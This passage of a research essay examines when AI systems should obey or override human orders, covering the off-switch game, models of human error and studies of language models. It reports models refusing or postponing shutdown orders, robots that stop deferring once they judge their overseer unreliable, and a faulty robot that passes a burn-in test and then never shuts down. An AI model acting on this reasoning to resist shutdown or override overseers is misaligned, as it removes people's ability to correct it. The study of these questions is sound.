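A recent version reads the input from the brain. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a cap that records electrical activity through the scalp, paired with a camera-based AI system that infers what the wearer is trying to do. Four people used it to move a cursor to eight targets and to move four blocks with a robotic arm, and all were significantly faster with the AI's help. One participant, paralysed from the waist down, finished the block task in about six and a half minutes with the AI's help and could not finish it without. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that the help multiplied the rate of hitting targets by 2.1 for the participants without impairments and by 3.9 for the paralysed participant,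 who succeeded at the block task 93 per cent of the time.

These gains are large, although they come from very few people, and they show how much a machine can help by departing from the literal signal. But the participants were not mistaken about what they wanted. The noise arose between their intention and the machine, so the machine did not overrule anyone by correcting it. The machine also had only a few possible goals to consider, and the review lists environments with unknown targets among the unsolved problems.

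*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests inferred intent with a far larger set of goals. Dragan and Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, also worked on this one. The test is an assistance game set in a simplified Minecraft. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start. Here the person has a blueprint of a house that the assistant cannot see. The assistant must watch what she does to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures she is building.

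With a simulated builder, the assistance-game assistant reduced the number of building actions from 245 to 179 and placed about 26 per cent of the structure itself. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions. Real participants rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants particularly liked how it handled correction. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one surplus block, it inferred the right height and removed the rest of the surplus.

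The robot in the supervision model also looks for the preference behind an instruction. In this experiment, doing so made the assistant more useful and more responsive to correction. The player was nearly always right, though, because she could see the blueprint. The experiment shows that a machine can infer complicated goals from behaviour, but it did not test whether the machine should overrule a person who is mistaken about her own goal.

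### Assistants that refuse or object

Some mistaken orders come from people who reason well but lack information. A guide dog, for example, refuses to lead its handler into the road when it sees a car that she cannot. The theorem that a robot should always obey a rational human does not cover this case, because it assumes that the human knows the reward of every action.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the handler and the dog as a leader who proposes actions and a follower who carries them out or blocks them. The leader can recognise actions that reach her goal, but only the follower can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The follower's best strategy is to block harmful actions and obey everything else, and the pair will reach the goal if a safe route exists.

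The follower earns a point for each harmful action it blocks and nothing for reaching the goal, so it would prefer to stay indefinitely in a situation where the leader keeps proposing harmful actions. Hornig and Mirsky call such situations safety traps. The leader avoids them by insisting on actions that reach the goal. This works because the follower loses a point for each harmless proposal it refuses. A robot that shared the human's reward, as in the supervision model, would not prefer to stay in a safety trap. Hornig and Mirsky also warn that a real assistant will sometimes misjudge what is harmful, which the follower in their model never does.

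A robot can disobey in milder ways than silently doing something else. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes five steps. The robot keeps a standing objective, such as its handler's safety, and interprets the handler's immediate request. It then infers the plan behind the request and checks that plan against both objectives. If they conflict, it mediates by suggesting an alternative, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the handler. A guide robot might notice that the next turn is safe but eventually leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage, and propose another route while there is still time to discuss it. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, give simulated robots a similar range of responses. In their study, people who rated written scenarios most trusted a robot that refused and offered a safer alternative.

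Language models can object in the same way, by telling the user about a mistake and leaving the decision with her, but they often fail to. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine work requests. The models corrected 80 to 99 per cent of the claims when they appeared alone, but went along with 19 to 90 per cent of those they had corrected once the claims were inside a request. GPT-5.1, since superseded, fell from correcting 96 per cent to 10 per cent. In a smaller model whose internal workings the researchers could inspect, the false words caused almost the same surprise in both settings, so the model had detected the error and complied anyway.

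This resembles the blindly obedient robot, which ignores evidence that an order is mistaken. But the requests also included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, so some of what the benchmark counts as failure may be a reasonable reading of what the user wanted.

Objections also have to be clear to do any good. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines responses in five languages and finds that when models object, they tend to do so indirectly and mix in agreement. In an accompanying study of 300 people, these ambiguous objections sometimes failed to correct misconceptions.

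A model that resists bad instructions may also resist being stopped. *The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models with two versions of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed reward. In one, the user orders the model to take a marshmallow immediately, although waiting would earn two. In the other, the user orders it to wait, although taking one immediately would earn more. Seven models mostly obeyed both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly disobeyed both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the order to take the smaller reward in all 20 trials but waited every time they were told to.

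The last two models show that a machine can reject a harmful instruction and still accept being held back. The robot in the supervision model doesn't distinguish the two, because it treats "stop" as one more piece of evidence about θ. But the marshmallow test is only a loose guide to how that robot would behave. In the test, the model is offered the marshmallows, so obeying does the user no obvious harm, and a machine that inferred preferences from orders would probably take "under no circumstances" as strong evidence of what she wanted.

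### The model of the human has to be right

Milli and colleagues call their analysis up to this point naive because it assumes that the robot's models are perfect. They consider it almost certain that a robot's model of human preferences and behaviour will be wrong. They write that the "autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret", and in their later simulations a robot that is unaware of something the human cares about can do worse than a blindly obedient one.

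Evidence from Minecraft suggests that the usual model of the human can be far from real behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder with recordings of real players. The model that approximates the noisily rational human of the supervision model was among the worst at predicting what people did next, and it completed 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while the real players completed 25 per cent. The models that predicted people well had learned from recordings of them, and the one that Laidlaw and colleagues chose for their assistant combined this learning with planning. An assistant can therefore have a better model of people than the usual one, but only for tasks where someone has collected data on how people behave.

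The toll-road example relies on the same condition. The car assumes that a minute is worth the same to the passenger on every trip, just as the supervision model holds θ fixed. If she chose the toll road on the fourth trip because she was late for a hospital appointment, the car would still calculate an 88 per cent chance of a slip and take the slower road.

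## The case for erring on the side of obedience

A robot that infers what people want can obey an order given by mistake or refuse a sound one. The car that refuses its late passenger makes the second error, and its own calculations don't reveal it. In the second half of their paper, Milli and colleagues work out which inference methods tend to make a robot obey mistaken orders rather than refuse sound ones when its model of the person is wrong.

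### The benefit of the doubt

The optimal robot averages over the possible values of θ, and its initial beliefs affect that average. Maximum likelihood, the method from the simulations that takes less computation, ignores those beliefs and uses only the θ that best explains the orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood robot is also more obedient at the start. It follows the human's first order whenever at least one robot that acts on an estimate of θ would.

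To see why, note that a robot of this type always takes the best action for some θ, so it can follow an order only if at least one θ makes the ordered action best. Suppose one does. Multiplying that θ by a large number means that the human cares more about everything in the same proportions, and a noisily rational human who cares more makes fewer mistakes. The probability that she would give this order therefore climbs towards 1 as θ grows. The estimate that makes the order most probable must put it above one half, and an action she would choose more than half the time is the best one for that estimate. (The probability never quite reaches 1, so the estimate would grow for ever unless the designer capped its size. A very high cap is enough.)

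The toll-road car shows the difference. Suppose surveys of other passengers lead it to start with a 90 per cent chance that a minute is worth £1 to its new passenger, and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth 20p. On the first trip, the toll road would save ten minutes for £6, and she orders the free road. With β at 2, her order multiplies the odds in favour of 20p by about 7.4, which still leaves a 55 per cent chance of £1. The optimal car now values a minute of her time at 64p on average. It therefore expects the toll road to be better by 39p and overrides her order. The maximum-likelihood car ignores the surveys, settles on 20p because that value makes her order more probable, and obeys.

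Obeying loses 39p on average if the surveys describe the passenger accurately, but if they describe a different sort of passenger, the optimal car has overruled her based on other people's tastes. The guarantee covers only the first order, though. After the four orders in the earlier example, 20p is still the likelier value, so the maximum-likelihood car refuses the fourth order, as the optimal car does.

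### When the robot misjudges the human's noise

Maximum likelihood has another advantage, which is that a wrong value of β does not change what the robot does. The probability of an order depends on θ and β only through the ratio θ/β. A robot that assumes twice the true noise therefore arrives at a θ twice as large, and doubling every weight leaves the ranking of actions as it was. (This requires that θ can grow freely, so a cap on its size can disturb the result while a single θ still explains every order.)

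The optimal robot lacks this robustness, because β determines how much weight the robot gives to orders relative to its initial beliefs. If the car with the survey data assumed its passenger was more reliable, with β at 1 instead of 2, her first order would multiply the odds by about 55, and the car would obey. Whether the car overrides her therefore depends on a number that its designers can only estimate. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason, in addition to the computing time saved, to prefer the approximation over the "optimal" policy.

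Later work supports the result about β and shows how narrow it is. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a system with a wrong model of human behaviour still learns the right reward from unlimited data. A system that assumes a Boltzmann-rational human ranks every policy correctly however wrong its noise level is, but not if it makes any other error. If the system only has to find the best policy, it can tolerate anyone who chooses the best action more often than any other in each situation. A system that assumes a perfectly rational human can tolerate no error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for the noise level. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a wide range of models can go badly wrong after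 an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate, which expresses how much less a person cares about later rewards.

When data is scarce and the robot averages over its beliefs, the noise level matters again. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people giving feedback to a robot in small grid worlds, where the robot had to choose among 1,000 candidate reward functions. Robots learned poorly when they overestimated people's reliability, but underestimating it did much less harm. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to underestimate a person's reliability when they cannot measure it.

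They also prove why the two errors are so unequal. When a person makes a mistake, the probability that the robot's model gives that choice under her true values falls exponentially as the reliability it assumes rises. Suppose the passenger values a minute at £1 but orders the free road by mistake, with £4 at stake. A car that assumes β = 2 gives that mistake a 12 per cent chance, so £1 remains plausible. If the car assumes she is more reliable, the chance falls to 1.8 per cent at β = 1 and 0.03 per cent at β = 0.5, where a single mistake is close to proof that she values a minute at 20p.

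A test with seven people agreed with the simulations. Participants found it hard to give good demonstrations because they had to steer on a slippery grid. The robot learned better from these demonstrations when it first measured each person's reliability. Doing so did not hurt its learning from simple comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The sample was small, however, and measuring reliability meant giving each person a goal and seeing how well they pursued it, which would be difficult outside a laboratory.

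It is harder to say how wrong a model can be before it becomes useless. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a tiny deviation from the assumed behaviour can produce a huge error in the inferred reward if it falls on exactly the actions that the robot recorded. Real people are unlikely to deviate in such a contrived way. If the probability of each choice varies smoothly enough with θ, in a sense the paper defines, the average squared error in θ is at most proportional to the gap between real and assumed behaviour, so better models of people guarantee a tighter limit on the error. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants machines to override people eventually, but it doesn't show how good today's models are.

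### Missing and surplus features

A more serious error is to leave out something the human cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated this by varying the number of features in the robot's model while keeping the human's reward the same. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes earned less than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with surplus features obeyed more than a robot with the true model, but still earned more than a blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the maximum advantage.

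An extreme case shows why missing features lead to disobedience. Suppose a robot that chooses among ten products knows only their prices. It can conclude only that its owner prefers low prices or high ones, so only the cheapest and most expensive products can be best in its model. If she orders any of the other eight, perhaps because it is the right size, the robot refuses. Further orders won't change this, because no preference in its model would make such an order sensible.

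The long-run effect of missing features follows from the simulation's settings. The best possible choice again yields about 4.7 per round, and following the human's orders yields roughly 3.3. A robot that tracks eight of the ten features eventually earns about 4.2, so it still improves on her orders. One that tracks only three earns about 2.5 however long it learns, so she would be better off with an obedient robot. A robot breaks even with obedience when it tracks roughly half the features.

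Surplus features have the opposite effect because they give the robot more ways to explain an order. A car that also tracks scenery, road surface and distance from the coast can attribute an odd choice of route to a preference for sea views, where a car with a simpler model would treat it as a mistake. As orders accumulate, the estimated weights on irrelevant features shrink towards zero and the car begins to identify real mistakes. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards a more complex model, since the extra features slow learning only temporarily. But adding twenty irrelevant features does not supply a relevant one that the designer forgot, and may only delay the point at which the robot becomes overconfident without it.

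### Testing the model during a burn-in period

Designers can make any of these robots more obedient by having it obey blindly with a probability that shrinks to zero over time, so the robot loses nothing in the long run. The simplest version is a burn-in period, a fixed number of rounds in which the robot follows every order. Milli and colleagues use the burn-in to test whether the robot's model has missing features.

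The test relies on the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot follows a first order whenever some θ makes that order best. In the simulation, with ten features and ten actions, some θ always does, so a robot with the right model should follow every first order. During the burn-in, the robot estimates θ from each order separately and checks whether it would have obeyed that order. If the share of orders that pass is close to one, the robot starts to act on its own estimate when the burn-in ends. Otherwise it concludes that its model is wrong and stays obedient. The price-only robot would fail the test quickly because it would disobey most of its owner's orders.

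With a burn-in of ten orders, the tested robot did better than an untested one when features were missing and just as well when none were. This safeguard has little downside, but the optimal robot could not easily use it, because no comparably simple property of its behaviour shows whether its model is complete.

However, the test detects only large gaps. If the robot tracks eight of the ten features, almost every order is still best for some θ, so the robot passes the test nearly every time. This is harmless in the long run in the simulation, where the eight-feature robot ends up outperforming a blindly obedient one because all ten features matter equally on average. In practice, a feature the designer forgets may outweigh all the others in a few situations, and ten ordinary orders are unlikely to include one of those situations.

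*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) replaces the single test with a continuing one. Whenever a person demonstrates a task to a robot arm or pushes it to correct its motion, the robot estimates how well any objective it can represent explains what she did, and uses that estimate to decide how to learn from her input. This addresses a weakness of ordinary uncertainty, which represents which of the robot's hypotheses may be true but not whether all of them are false. The method protects the robot from learning the wrong thing from her input, but a robot could avoid that mistake and still decline to do what she asked.

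### Assuming that the overseer is rational

With all these methods, the robot can still eventually conclude that the human is making mistakes. A more radical option is to build a robot that assumes its overseer is rational whatever the evidence, so that it can never reach that conclusion. This option follows from a theorem about the off-switch game proved by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but it is not an established proposal, and they do not recommend it.

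The theorem depends on what the robot believes about the human. If the robot is sure that she is rational, it never expects to lose by waiting for her decision, however often she errs. In the supervision model, the same belief makes the optimal robot blindly obedient.

The price depends on who is right about the action. Take the earlier robot whose belief has μ = σ = 1, and let its human lapse 20 per cent of the time. A robot with an accurate view of her would act without waiting, since it stops deferring at a lapse rate of 7.1 per cent. A robot that assumes she is rational waits. Now suppose that the robot's belief about the action may itself be wrong, and that the true mean may be −1:

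| True mean of U | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as the robot believes | 1 | 0.85 | loses 0.15 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.15 | saves 0.85 |

If the designer assigns probability q to the bad case, waiting is worthwhile when 0.85q is greater than 0.15(1 − q), or when q is above 15 per cent. This threshold rises with the lapse rate, from about 3 per cent for a human who lapses one time in ten to 27 per cent for one who lapses three times in ten. For a human who decides by coin flip it is 50 per cent, and at that probability the designer should not want the robot to act anyway.

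One objection to this argument is that a designer who sees a 20 per cent chance that the true mean is −1 could include that chance in the robot's belief. The robot would then decide to wait without any false assumption about the human. The assumption is therefore useful only against doubts that the designer cannot put into the robot's belief, such as a suspicion that the software that forms the belief has a fault, or that its model leaves out something nobody has thought of. Those doubts are what motivate erring towards obedience, so the objection narrows the case for the assumption but does not defeat it.

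The assumption also restores less deference than it seems to. For a robot with μ = 2 and σ = 1, the apparent gain from asking a rational human is about 0.008, and with μ = 3 it is 0.0004, so a small penalty for interrupting her would make either robot act without asking her. The theorem's other conditions still apply, including that the human knows as much as the robot.

### What a robot learns from people it thinks infallible

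Assuming that everything the human does is perfectly rational damages the robot's learning, most directly when her choices contradict each other. Under this assumption, Benavoli and colleagues write the probability of a person's choices as a product of terms, each of which is 1 if a given taste curve fits that choice and 0 if it doesn't. If someone prefers more butter in her risotto on Monday and less on Tuesday, no curve fits both choices, so the product is zero for every curve and the robot has no belief left to act on. Benavoli and colleagues solve this by adding noise to the choices, which amounts to dropping the assumption.

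The same problem arises on the toll-road passenger's fourth trip, when she agrees to pay £6 to save ten minutes, having earlier declined. A car that assumes she is infallible must then give zero probability to both the possibilities that she values a minute at £1 and at 20p. If it can consider other values, the only one left is exactly 60p, at which she would not care which road it took.

Mistaken orders that contradict nothing do less obvious damage. If the passenger's first order is a mistake, the car becomes certain that a minute is worth 20p to her. It still obeys any orders she gives, but when it plans a trip by itself it will act on the mistaken value. This certainty also weakens the deference that the assumption was meant to protect, because a robot that learns too quickly from its overseer soon expects to gain nothing by asking her.

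Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and optimism, in small random environments and a driving task. Robots that treated these people as noisily rational often ended up with worse beliefs than they started with. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The robot infers that the larger reward is not worth much more to her. A robot that assumed perfect rationality could not even attribute her choice to random error.

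In these simulations, a better description of the person's bias helped the robot, and a rough one was often enough. A robot that knew which kind of bias a person had, but not how strong it was, did better in many cases than one that assumed noisy rationality. (Whether a robot can discover the bias from behaviour alone is a separate problem.) When the robot modelled the bias correctly, it learned more about the values of some biased people than about those of rational ones. In the driving task, a driver who planned far ahead merged in the same way whatever her preferences, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching her. The most short-sighted driver behaved differently depending on how much she cared about speed, and the robot learned about half of what there was to know, information it would have lost by assuming she was rational.

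Assuming that the human's veto is perfect also distorts what the robot proposes. The robot expects a bad proposal to do no harm, because the human will stop it. It therefore prefers a gamble with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, which it values at about 1.2, to a sure gain of 1. If the human decides wrongly 20 per cent of the time, the gamble is worth 0.72 and the sure gain 0.8, so the robot has chosen the worse and riskier option.

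Finally, a capable system may discover that the assumption of zero human error is false. In Bayesian updating, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the system observes, but a system that has read about people knows that they make mistakes and needs that knowledge to predict what they will do. Any training that rewards accurate prediction therefore works against the assumption. Designers would have to keep the system's knowledge of human error out of the part that decides whether to defer, and keep doing so as the system learned or built successors.

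### Confining the assumption to the off switch

Most of this damage comes from applying the assumption to everything the human does. Ghosal and colleagues give each type of feedback, including emergency stops, its own noise level. A designer could therefore treat demonstrations and ordinary orders as noisy, as they advise, and presses of the switch as reliable. In the Boltzmann model, the robot waits when the noise it assumes at the switch is below σ²/(2|μ|). Both choices favour deference, because trusting the switch more lowers the assumed noise, and learning cautiously from the other feedback can leave the robot with a larger σ, which raises the threshold.

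The assumption can be narrower still. Assuming a fully rational overseer means trusting her when she allows an action as well as when she stops one, but only her authority to stop the robot needs protecting. Consider a robot with μ = −1 and σ = 1, which would shut itself down if left to its own judgement. If it assumes the human is rational, it proposes the action and takes her approval as proof that the action is good. With a lapse rate of 20 per cent, this loses 0.15 on average, and it adds no safety if the robot's low estimate of the action was correct. A better rule is to assume that she never presses the switch by mistake but may approve a bad action. Under that rule, the robot with μ = 1 still waits for her, since it expects every press to spare it a loss. The robot with μ = −1 calculates that asking is worth about −0.13 and shuts itself down.

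The remaining difficulty is deciding what the robot should learn when the human presses the off switch. For the robot with μ = σ = 1 and a human who lapses 20 per cent of the time, 57 per cent of presses are mistakes, and the action she has just stopped is still worth 0.51 on average. A robot that believes every press is correct puts the value at about −0.53 and permanently gives up a useful action. If it instead accounts for her lapses accurately, it can propose the action again later, but it also knows, while it is switched off or about to be, that the press was probably a mistake. It then accepts being switched off only because its designers have barred it from using that knowledge in the decision. The assumption that the human is rational no longer describes what the robot believes about her, and serves instead as a rule that it must let her turn it off.

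## How an AI that judges its overseer unreliable stops deferring

A robot with no such rule has to estimate how often its overseer makes mistakes, and it can revise the estimate each time it watches her decide. Once the estimate passes the deference threshold, which can happen after a single decision, the robot stops deferring to her.

### From one mistake to no more questions

Take the robot with μ = σ = 1 again and let it face a long series of separate actions, with the same belief about each. It gains by waiting as long as the human's lapse rate is below 7.1 per cent, but now it has to guess that rate. It gives a 90 per cent chance that she is careful and lapses 2 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent chance that she is careless and lapses 20 per cent of the time. (The figures in this example follow from the earlier formula for lapses, Δ = 0.083 − 1.167e. They do not come from a published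 paper.)

Δ depends only on the average of the two error rates, because each extra percentage point of error changes Δ by the same amount. The average starts at 3.8 per cent, so the robot defers. Then the human presses the switch, and the robot concludes that she has stopped a good action.

| What the robot has seen | Chance that she is careless | Estimated lapse rate | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
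| Nothing yet | 10% | 3.8% | +0.04 |
| One mistake | 53% | 11.5% | −0.05 |
| One mistake and five correct decisions | 29% | 7.2% | just below 0 |
| One mistake and six correct decisions | 25% | 6.5% | +0.01 |

A careless human is ten times as likely as a careful one to make a mistake, so a mistake multiplies the odds that she is careless by ten. A correct decision multiplies those odds by 0.82, a much smaller change, because a careless human also decides correctly 80 per cent of the time. The robot would need to see six correct decisions before it deferred again, but it sees none because it has stopped asking.

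If she is in fact careful, she is worse off once the robot stops deferring. Her own lapses would have lost her 0.023 per decision on average, and the robot's mistakes lose her 0.083. The order of the evidence makes no difference, so a lapse in any of her first six decisions ends the robot's deference. A careful human has an 11 per cent chance of making at least one lapse in those six decisions.

A robot that plans ahead may have reason to keep asking even though asking again loses 0.05 on average, because it may learn that she is careful after all. If it expects about sixteen or more decisions of the same kind, it gains by asking until she makes another mistake. The one-round game leaves out this reason for asking because it has no later decisions.

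The robot may also have been too quick to call the press a mistake, and it stops deferring after one press only if it is sure of that. If it never finds out what the stopped action was worth, it should allow for the 15.9 per cent chance that the action was harmful. A careful human would press the switch 17 per cent of the time and a careless one 30 per cent, so a press multiplies the odds of carelessness by 1.7 instead of ten. The estimated lapse rate then rises only to 4.9 per cent, and the robot keeps deferring until there have been three presses in a row.

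The estimate can also cross the threshold before she has made any mistake, if the robot starts to propose things that are harder to judge. If she misjudges 2 per cent of steps, and any misjudged step makes her verdict on the whole plan wrong, her error rate is 5.9 per cent for a three-step plan and 7.8 per cent for a four-step plan. If both plans looked as promising as the actions above, the robot would ask about the shorter one and carry out the longer one without asking. Designers could make it ask about one step at a time, but that would take up more of her time, which gives the robot another reason not to ask. Small steps can also be hard to judge. For example, nobody can tell from a string of bits what will happen when a machine sends it over a network.

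### Marking her decisions with its own answers

Pressing the off switch is a mistake if the action would have been good. A stopped action has no outcome to inspect, so the robot can only judge the press by its own estimate of the action's value. When the overseer allows an action, the robot sees the result but still values it by its own idea of what she wants. If that idea is wrong, the robot will count some of her correct decisions as errors.

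Suppose the robot gets the sign of U wrong in a share w of cases, and the human lapses in a share e, independently of the robot's errors. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

rate of disagreement = w(1 − e) + e(1 − w)

With w at 10 per cent and e at 2 per cent, the robot and the overseer disagree 11.6 per cent of the time. A robot that trusts its own scores attributes every disagreement to her, so it estimates her lapse rate at 11.6 per cent and stops deferring, although she errs a fifth as often as it does. Swapping w and e gives the same disagreement rate, so the robot cannot tell from the number of disagreements who is at fault. With this overseer, it passes the threshold once it is wrong about 5.4 per cent of actions. A robot with worse values judges her less competent, so the robots that most need correction are the most likely to reject it.

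An order to shut down for good is especially easy to misread in this way. In a game with many rounds, shutting down ends all later rounds, so a robot that still has something useful to propose would rather skip one action than shut down. Designers can give the human a third answer, "wait", which blocks the action but leaves the robot on. A rational human would then say "off" only if the robot had nothing worthwhile left to offer, so the robot could safely comply. But if the robot knows that the human makes mistakes, and is confident that its remaining proposals are good, it will seem to the robot that she said "off" when she meant "wait".

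None of this can happen in the original off-switch game, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U matches the distribution from which U is drawn. They left the effects of a wrong model to later work. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a case in which the model is wrong. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an older name for assistance games.)

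Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The risky action's worth depends on θ, a fact about the human's values that only she knows. Nine times in ten the robot has the right reward function and can learn from her orders which action to take. One time in ten a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so it takes that action whatever she orders. In 5 per cent of all cases this loses 50, which lowers the average payoff to about −1 even if she gives the best possible orders. The faulty robot also ignores orders to shut down.

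The robot in this example goes wrong because of its mistaken values, not its opinion of the human, who it assumes chooses at random less than 1 per cent of the time. Under those values the risky action is best in both cases, so the robot has to treat an order to do anything else as one of her rare random choices. Carey keeps the assumed error rate fixed. If the robot estimated the rate from experience, as in the lapse example, each correct order to take the safe action would raise its estimate. It would then begin to disregard her on other matters, including those where its values are right.

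Carey points out that this does not contradict the theorem of Milli and colleagues that a robot never loses on average by departing from orders. The theorem requires a correct belief about θ, given the orders so far, and a robot with the wrong reward function doesn't have one. The burn-in test, in which the robot follows every order for a while and checks whether its model can explain them, would catch some faulty robots, but Carey describes one that it would miss. This robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, so it predicts the human's orders perfectly during the burn-in. Once it is free to choose, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would pass the test and then never shut down.

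### Whether more evidence would restore deference

One reply to these examples is that a good Bayesian reasoner never becomes uncorrectable. As long as it gives some probability to being wrong, enough evidence will change its mind. Suppose an AI believes at odds of a billion to one that someone's favourite ice cream is vanilla, not chocolate, and thinks people name their real favourite nine times out of ten. Each request for chocolate then multiplies the odds in favour of chocolate by nine, so ten requests are enough to overturn its belief.

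A well-calibrated AI, one whose 90 per cent predictions come true 90 per cent of the time, should also seldom need so much correction. If it is 99.9 per cent sure of something, the chance that later evidence will ever lower its confidence to 50 per cent is at most one in 500. And if its designers are plainly alarmed and trying to switch it off, when its theory of their wishes implied that this would almost never happen, it should suspect that the theory leaves something out. On this view, an AI stops deferring to people only after they give it many instructions that really are mistaken, and in that case they have little reason to complain.

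But the argument relies on the AI having the right model of how people express what they want. Suppose the AI believes that people who love vanilla are embarrassed by such a plain taste, and ask for chocolate as often as people who love chocolate do. A request for chocolate then gives it no evidence about which flavor a person prefers. If it starts out believing that she prefers vanilla, it will keep bringing her vanilla even if she asks for chocolate a thousand times. It would be easier to correct if it were unsure whether people are embarrassed, because it could then learn from her repeated requests.

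Russell defends a version of the Bayesian reply in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors on *Corrigibility*. Their comments appear in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Russell argues that an AI that starts with a weak opinion about human values will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing, and that it should never become absolutely certain of something false. He adds that if the AI's final idea of human values were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI.

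Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring well before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts. It can predict when this will happen and protect itself from shutdown in advance. He also expects any rule people currently know how to write to lead to values far from human ones. The post's author doesn't take a side, but says the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

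The lapse example supports Yudkowsky on the narrower question of when an AI stops listening. If the robot considers only the next decision, it stops asking when it is just 53 per cent sure that its overseer is careless rather than careful. A few more observations would lead it to ask again, but it doesn't collect them.

Russell's position is strongest for an AI that assigns some probability to the truth, interprets people correctly and continues to watch them. Carey objects that designers cannot count on building such an AI. It would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can reason over all possible worlds and all possible values. Designers will use approximations, which would have to be free of serious bugs. Calling an AI well calibrated assumes that its confidence is justified, but that is in doubt when someone tries to switch it off. Carey therefore wants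 a shutdown mechanism that works even if the rest of the design is wrong.

### Experiments with language models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a language model's obedience to a stop order depends on how competent the overseer seems. Researchers have tested stop orders and have varied people's expertise, but only in separate experiments.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop orders into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks and asked seven models to respond. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections, six wordings of the order and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of tests on the three collections. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable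 5 failed in at most 0.3 per cent of tests on each collection, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

The tests gave no indication of the operator's competence, but doubts about who was giving the order had a large effect on compliance. In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5 and from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen, but fell slightly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The order's wording also affected compliance in those runs. Non-compliance was 3.1 per cent when the order cited a human overseer's request for an emergency halt and 31.1 per cent when it cited a nearly exhausted token budget (the amount of text a model may process).

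Some refusals resemble those of a robot that judges the order to be a mistake. Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown order was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. In the collection drawn from real developers' conversations, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the signature check had succeeded. The most common reason models gave there, in about a quarter of non-compliant responses, was that the task came first. Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons models give may not be what drives their behaviour. They also tested only how models responded to an order that had already arrived, so a model that persuaded its operator never to give one would pass.

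The closest test of perceived competence is in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), where models answered economics questions and a user then disputed the answer neutrally, assertively or as an expert in the field. The models were generally more likely to yield as the user's claimed authority rose. For Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, the claim of expertise made yielding more likely overall. For GPT-5.4, it changed only how steeply yielding increased with the model's own uncertainty, and for Olmo 3.1 32B it did both.

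The off-switch game predicts roughly this, since a robot should defer more when it is unsure and when the human seems reliable. A model that yields more to experts than to people who sound like amateurs might also obey experts' stop orders more readily. But the model loses nothing by conceding a point about economics, while obeying a stop order means abandoning a task. Training may also have taught models to treat factual disagreements and stop orders differently.

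Other studies confirm that models' responses depend on how competent a person seems. In the five scenarios of *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), models offered larger loans and more hours of babysitting to people described as competent and honest. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) separated authority from accuracy and found that models gave more weight to answers labelled as coming from human experts than to those labelled as coming from other models.

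Such sensitivity can also make a model defer too much. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models trained to please human evaluators learn to treat any challenge as a sign that they were wrong. They may then defer to an overseer who is mistaken. This reverses the circularity described above, because the model attributes every disagreement to its own error rather than the overseer's. That is safer when the overseer orders it to stop, but unhelpful when she asks whether its work is correct.

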